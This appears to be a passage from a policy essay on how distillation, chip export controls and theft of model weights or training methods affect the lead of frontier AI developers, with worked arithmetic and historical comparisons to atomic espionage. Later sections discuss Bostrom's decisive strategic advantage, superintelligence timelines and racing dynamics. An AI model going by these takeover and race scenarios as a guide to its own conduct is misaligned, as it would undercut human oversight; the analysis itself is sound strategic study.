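A follower that is 12 months behind might have a quarter of the leader's compute and no distilled answers, or an eighth of the compute and plenty of them. We can't tell which from the lag alone. In this example, a follower with half the compute and plenty of distilled answers could catch up completely. That is unrealistic, because the follower can't distil the leader's model before it has access to it, and it still needs time to train its own.

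The Kimi K3 case combines both explanations. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build the model and of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Later documents appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned chips inside China, though the company disputed them (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). With the usual eight chips each, those servers would hold 256 chips, far too few to explain a model of that size.

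Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced American chips to a data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running 750 H100s for three months at typical efficiency would give roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what outside researchers estimate went into OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the rule was announced, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

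The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027. As with the Soviet copies of IBM's computers, Moonshot's lag grows until its next release. If each of its models came out five months behind the leader, the company would be 17 months behind just before the next release on a yearly schedule, compared with 11 months on a six-month schedule.

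Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Even so, one of Reuters' sources thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Distillation also requires chips, since a company needs compute to train on the answers it collects.

Distillation saves the leading Chinese companies perhaps one to four months on a major model. The low end is based on the delay to GLM-5.5. If distillation saved much more than four months, Chinese models would be about a year behind without it. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how much their developers can learn from papers and recruits, and given their own improvements in design. Losing rented chips would apparently delay each Moonshot model by at least six months, so compute probably matters more to that company than distillation. The six-month figure comes from a forecast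 by unnamed people, made when Moonshot had a strong reason to want the rule relaxed.

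## What would stolen weights or methods do to a lead in AI?

There is no public record of anyone stealing the weights of a leading model, and nobody has measured how much time stolen AI methods have saved. Any estimate of the effect on a lead therefore has to rely on reasoning about how developers build and use models. Participants in a discussion of AI and cyberattacks, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), described the theft of weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk and worried that many companies protected their weights too weakly.

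### A working model or the knowledge to build one

A thief who takes the weights of a leading model has its abilities at once, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues pointed out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report for the American research institute RAND. The thief can run the model, or train it further for a special purpose, without doing any research. A thief who takes a method still has to train a model, but can use the method in every model it trains from then on.

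The RAND report rates some methods as more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a method can improve many models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This made language models much easier to use. Someone who had learned the technique before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

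That holds only for a thief with enough compute, data and skilled engineers. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million worth of computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a follower with a complete training method could skip many expensive experiments. It would still need the chips for the final run and people who could make the method work on them.

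Post-training methods, which developers apply after the basic training is complete, can add a good deal of ability cheaply. A small group could use one on a model it had downloaded.

Weights reveal little about how their owner made them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay written in about an hour, argues that a thief would learn the model's architecture but not which training data the developer chose or which experiments failed. Banerjee allows for two exceptions. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, the model might be able to describe some of the company's secrets. And an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research would help a thief build its successors even if it contained no secrets. A reader replied that current models probably were not trained on the recipes used to make them, which would make the first exception rare.

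The time saved by stealing weights also depends on what the thief could have downloaded legally. By one measure in the previous section, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Someone who only wants to run a good model therefore gains about four months by stealing one that is already on sale, and more by stealing an unreleased one. For the same reason, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much.

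The two kinds of theft may happen together since, as Banerjee notes, anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. The combination could be worth more than the two thefts separately, as with the design and the process in the toy weapons project. A follower with both could run the stolen model immediately and use the methods to build the next one.

### How quickly would the gap reopen?

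The best score on the index that Epoch AI uses to compare models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Suppose a follower is eight months behind, which is 9.3 points at that rate, and steals a model that is three months old by the time the follower has it running. The gap falls to three months, or 3.5 points, so the theft gains the follower five months, or 5.8 points.

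How the gap changes next depends on how fast each side improves. It returns to 9.3 points after 12 × 5.8 / (leader's pace − follower's pace) months, with both paces in points a year. In the table, the follower's own pace is 80% of the leader's original pace, or 11.2 points a year.

| After the theft | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months until the old gap returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower builds on the stolen model at its own pace | 14 | 11.2 | 25 |
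| Follower cannot build on the stolen model | 14 | 0 at first | 5 |
| Leader's pace doubles, follower's does not | 28 | 11.2 | 4 |
| Both paces double | 28 | 22.4 | 12–13 |
| Follower reaches the leader's doubled pace | 28 | 28 | Never |

In the first case, the leader regains the five months in about two years. The follower is still better off for the theft at that point, because without it, at the same pace, it would have been 13 months behind instead of eight.

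The second case fits Banerjee's view of weights better. The follower uses the stolen model as it is, while its own researchers carry on from where they were. They need a little over six months to match it, and after that the follower is where it would have been without the theft. The first case therefore assumes that the follower has also obtained the methods, or can learn enough from the model to improve on it.

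If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's does not, the old gap of 9.3 points returns in about four months. The follower is then only four months behind, because the leader now covers those points in four months instead of eight. A government that cares about how much better its models are would have the same lead as it did with the eight-month lag, while one that cares about when its rival will reach a certain ability would see a lag half as long.

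Such a change of pace has happened before. According to Epoch AI, the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the rate. The pace may be changing again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's November newsletter reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise of 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 a year, though two scores are not enough to establish a trend.

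The last two cases matter if the leader speeds up because its models do much of its research. A follower that steals such a model might also speed up. If it only doubles its own pace, the old gap returns in about a year. If it reaches the leader's pace, the gap stays at 3.5 points while their paces match. Matching the leader would be hard, because a model does more research when more copies of it run at once, and a follower with an eighth of the leader's chips could run about an eighth as many copies.

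Outsiders might not notice a theft of this size in the scores. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% confidence interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That five-point range equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate, which is nearly as large as the gain from the theft in the example.

### How long does a method stay exclusive?

A stolen method, like any other stolen knowledge, saves at most the time the follower would have taken to learn it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for how long a method gives an advantage, which they expect to range from weeks to years. It can end when others discover the method or something better replaces it.

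DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI scored R1 higher than both OpenAI models. The RAND report gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse engineer. A training trick that leaves no visible sign in the finished product would probably stay secret longer.

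Leading companies can also make the same discovery almost at once. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, held that the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on 16 October one of the company's internal models found, without human input, the core of a method fast enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. If Anthropic had kept its result secret, it would have been the only company with a refutation for at most ten days.

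This case probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. The question was famous, so both companies knew what to look for, and they had models of similar strength. A follower with weaker models might have needed much longer. A discovery that a company keeps secret also doesn't appear in any comparison, so the known cases over-represent ideas that spread quickly. British government cryptographers had two basic ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, several years before academic researchers found and published them in 1976 and 1978.

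According to figures in the RAND report, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate applies to a leader's secret work, a thief who took everything the leader had learned in the past eight months would need roughly half as much compute for the same performance. The thief would have to keep stealing to maintain the benefit, as the Stasi did, because its rivals would go on finding new methods.

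### Why the leader's compute still counts

Even a follower who knew every method would not match a leader with more compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses this as *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is the number of operations a developer uses for training, *p* is the finished model's performance, and *f* stands for how well current methods turn operations into performance.

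Better methods make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys more performance, so the developer with the largest budget moves on to something new. Pilz and colleagues conclude that abilities spread over time while the largest investors keep reaching new ones first.

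In these terms, a thief who steals all the leader's methods gets the leader's *f* but keeps its own, smaller *b*, so its next model is still weaker. The theft can remove the part of the lead that comes from secrecy, but not the part that comes from spending. A thief who steals weights gets the leader's *p* once, but its next model depends on its own *f* and *b*.

Their model has no measured curves and assumes that compute largely determines performance, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a larger budget is worth. They also describe conditions in which the advantage shrinks. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and extra compute now adds almost nothing. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, a stolen model may remain as useful to the thief as the leader's newest one. The advantage can grow where models compete directly,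 as in financial trading, because a slightly better model may take most of the profit.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. He compared six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Gap between the two (months) |
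|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom noted that the follower often had help from spies and published information, so these gaps already include the effect of theft. Without spying, the gap for the fission bomb would have been longer, probably five to seven years. The upper end comes from Holloway's judgement in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information.

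Whether gaps like these are long enough depends on how fast AI improves at the critical time. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes Bostrom's view that a project starting just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He imagined a project that needs nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the leader finishes three months before the rival's system reaches the self-improving stage.

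A theft could change that result without reversing it. If the follower stole a model and cut its delay from six months to two, its system would start improving itself one month before the leader finished, but would still reach superintelligence two months after the leader. Whether those two months were decisive would depend on what the leader could do with them, which neither the historical gaps nor the arithmetic shows.

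Bostrom also thought that even a follower who watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader of KatjaGrace's post asked why, since anyone with the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. The first reader's point is stronger for stolen weights than for most of the technologies in Bostrom's table, because the thief has a finished product to run.

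The economist Robin Hanson has disputed that one project could get so far ahead, partly because innovations leak to rivals. In a passage quoted by KatjaGrace, Hanson said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He said that getting many details right mattered much more, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on earlier designs.

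If Hanson is right, a long lead depends on a great many details, some of them tacit, and a follower who stole any single secret would still have to obtain the rest. The RAND report cites the transformer as evidence that a very important idea can be simple and easy to pass on. Hanson's experience of AI research ended long before the transformer was invented. But Google published the transformer, so the case is weak evidence of how long such an idea would stay secret if a company tried to protect it.

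Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to the same post, argued that a small group with better technology usually sells it or loses its advantage, because the rest of the world does more research in total. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a company that spent $100 billion would need to become about 100 times as productive, which is still an enormous increase but easier to imagine if AI can do research.

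AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* challenges the assumption that trade and theft will keep rivals level when progress is gradual. A leader that keeps its innovations to itself might lengthen its lead without a sudden jump. Lengthening the lead depends on the leader's security as well as its research, because a rival who could regularly steal its models would not fall far behind.

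The AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast published in 2025, gives theft a larger role. In its supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected China to stay about six months behind the best American models until early 2027 and then steal the weights of one of them. Several organisations measured a similar gap in 2026. Dean also expected methods to be much harder to protect than weights, because a month's most important findings might fit into ten kilobytes of text and about a thousand employees would know many of them.

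Those two forecasts are in some tension. If China could easily obtain methods in 2025 and 2026, it is not obvious why it would remain six months behind until it stole a model. A shortage of compute could explain the lag, as the model by Pilz and colleagues would imply. China might also have learned about methods without being able to get them to work.

### How stealing a model differs from stealing a bomb

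Some writers on AI governance have used the history of atomic espionage to judge how much spies could speed up a rival's AI. They argue that spying will matter more if progress depends on a few abstract ideas than if it comes mainly from larger models and more chips. They also doubt that spies can pass on research judgement, the sense of which experiments are worth trying, because people learn it by working with experienced colleagues.

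The strongest reason to expect AI theft to save more time than atomic espionage did is that a model's weights are the finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of a bomb, but they still had to make the plutonium, shape the parts and test them. A stolen copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, and the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. Running the model takes competent engineers, but not the craft skill that went into training it.

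The strongest reason to expect theft to save less time in AI is that nobody can copy compute. A thief needs chips to run the model, more chips to serve many users or do research with it, and still more to train a successor. A shortage of chips would limit the thief much as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet bomb project. But a country needed only a limited amount of plutonium for its first bomb, and even a few bombs changed its position, whereas a country that can run ten times as many copies of the same AI model can usually do far more with it.

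Models also go out of date sooner than bomb designs. The design that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 still made a powerful weapon years later, whatever the Americans built next. A stolen model that starts three months behind the best one will be about 15 months behind a year later if the thief cannot improve it and the leader keeps its pace. This matters less for tasks that the stolen model already does well enough, such as certain cyberattacks, at least until defenders have better models.

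Finally, followers in AI can learn a great deal lawfully. They can pay to use AI models and download slightly weaker ones, while nobody had similar access to atomic bombs in 1945. Theft therefore saves them less time than it otherwise would. This applies less to models that a company uses only internally. If the leader stopped selling its best models, its rivals would lose much of what they now learn by using them, and stealing the weights would save more time.

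### Would fear of theft make the leader race harder?

A lead gives a careful developer time to test a dangerous model before building a stronger one. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that democratic countries need a healthy lead as a margin for error around the arrival of superintelligence. In the worked example, a theft cuts the lead from eight months to three. A leader that had planned five months of safety work could no longer do it without falling behind. A leader that expected the theft might drop that work and use its lead before it shrank.

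Formal models of races support part of this argument. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that developers take the greatest risks when they are hostile to one another, know how far their rivals have got and are close together. Espionage could bring about all three conditions, which would give people who care about safety but not about who wins a reason to want less espionage. The usual protection is secrecy, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a model, and strict background checks may exclude careful researchers.

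But a smaller gap does not always make a race more dangerous. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how a state's position in a race affects the risks it takes. A state far behind a hostile rival may think that neglecting safety is its only chance of winning. If theft brings it closer, it has less reason to take risks, though the leader has more.

Theft also makes racing less rewarding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

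Suppose the country that holds back can steal what the other develops. Racing alone might then be worth less than 3, because the winner couldn't keep its advantage. In that case, a country that expected its rival to hold back would no longer have a reason to race. If it expected its rival to race, it would still race too, unless stealing made being behind better than an open race. Fear of theft could therefore lead to restraint, but only between countries that trust each other to hold back, and a theft would damage that trust.

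If a leader responds to theft by improving its models faster, the thief's models will improve faster too. Suppose the follower can always steal the leader's model from three months ago. If the leader doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, its lead grows from 3.5 to 7 points, but the follower is still three months behind and its models also improve twice as fast. That may suit a leader that needs the best model in a direct contest. But if the main danger is what a hostile government could do with a powerful model, better security would be worth more than extra speed.

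In Dean's forecast, the theft of an American model leads the American government to help the leading company tighten its security, and the race with China intensifies. Dean expected that moving from protection against criminal gangs to protection against the most capable states would take about a year. If leading models improve by 14 points a year, a model stolen at the start of that year would be 14 points further behind by the end. A follower that could keep stealing throughout the year would not fall behind.
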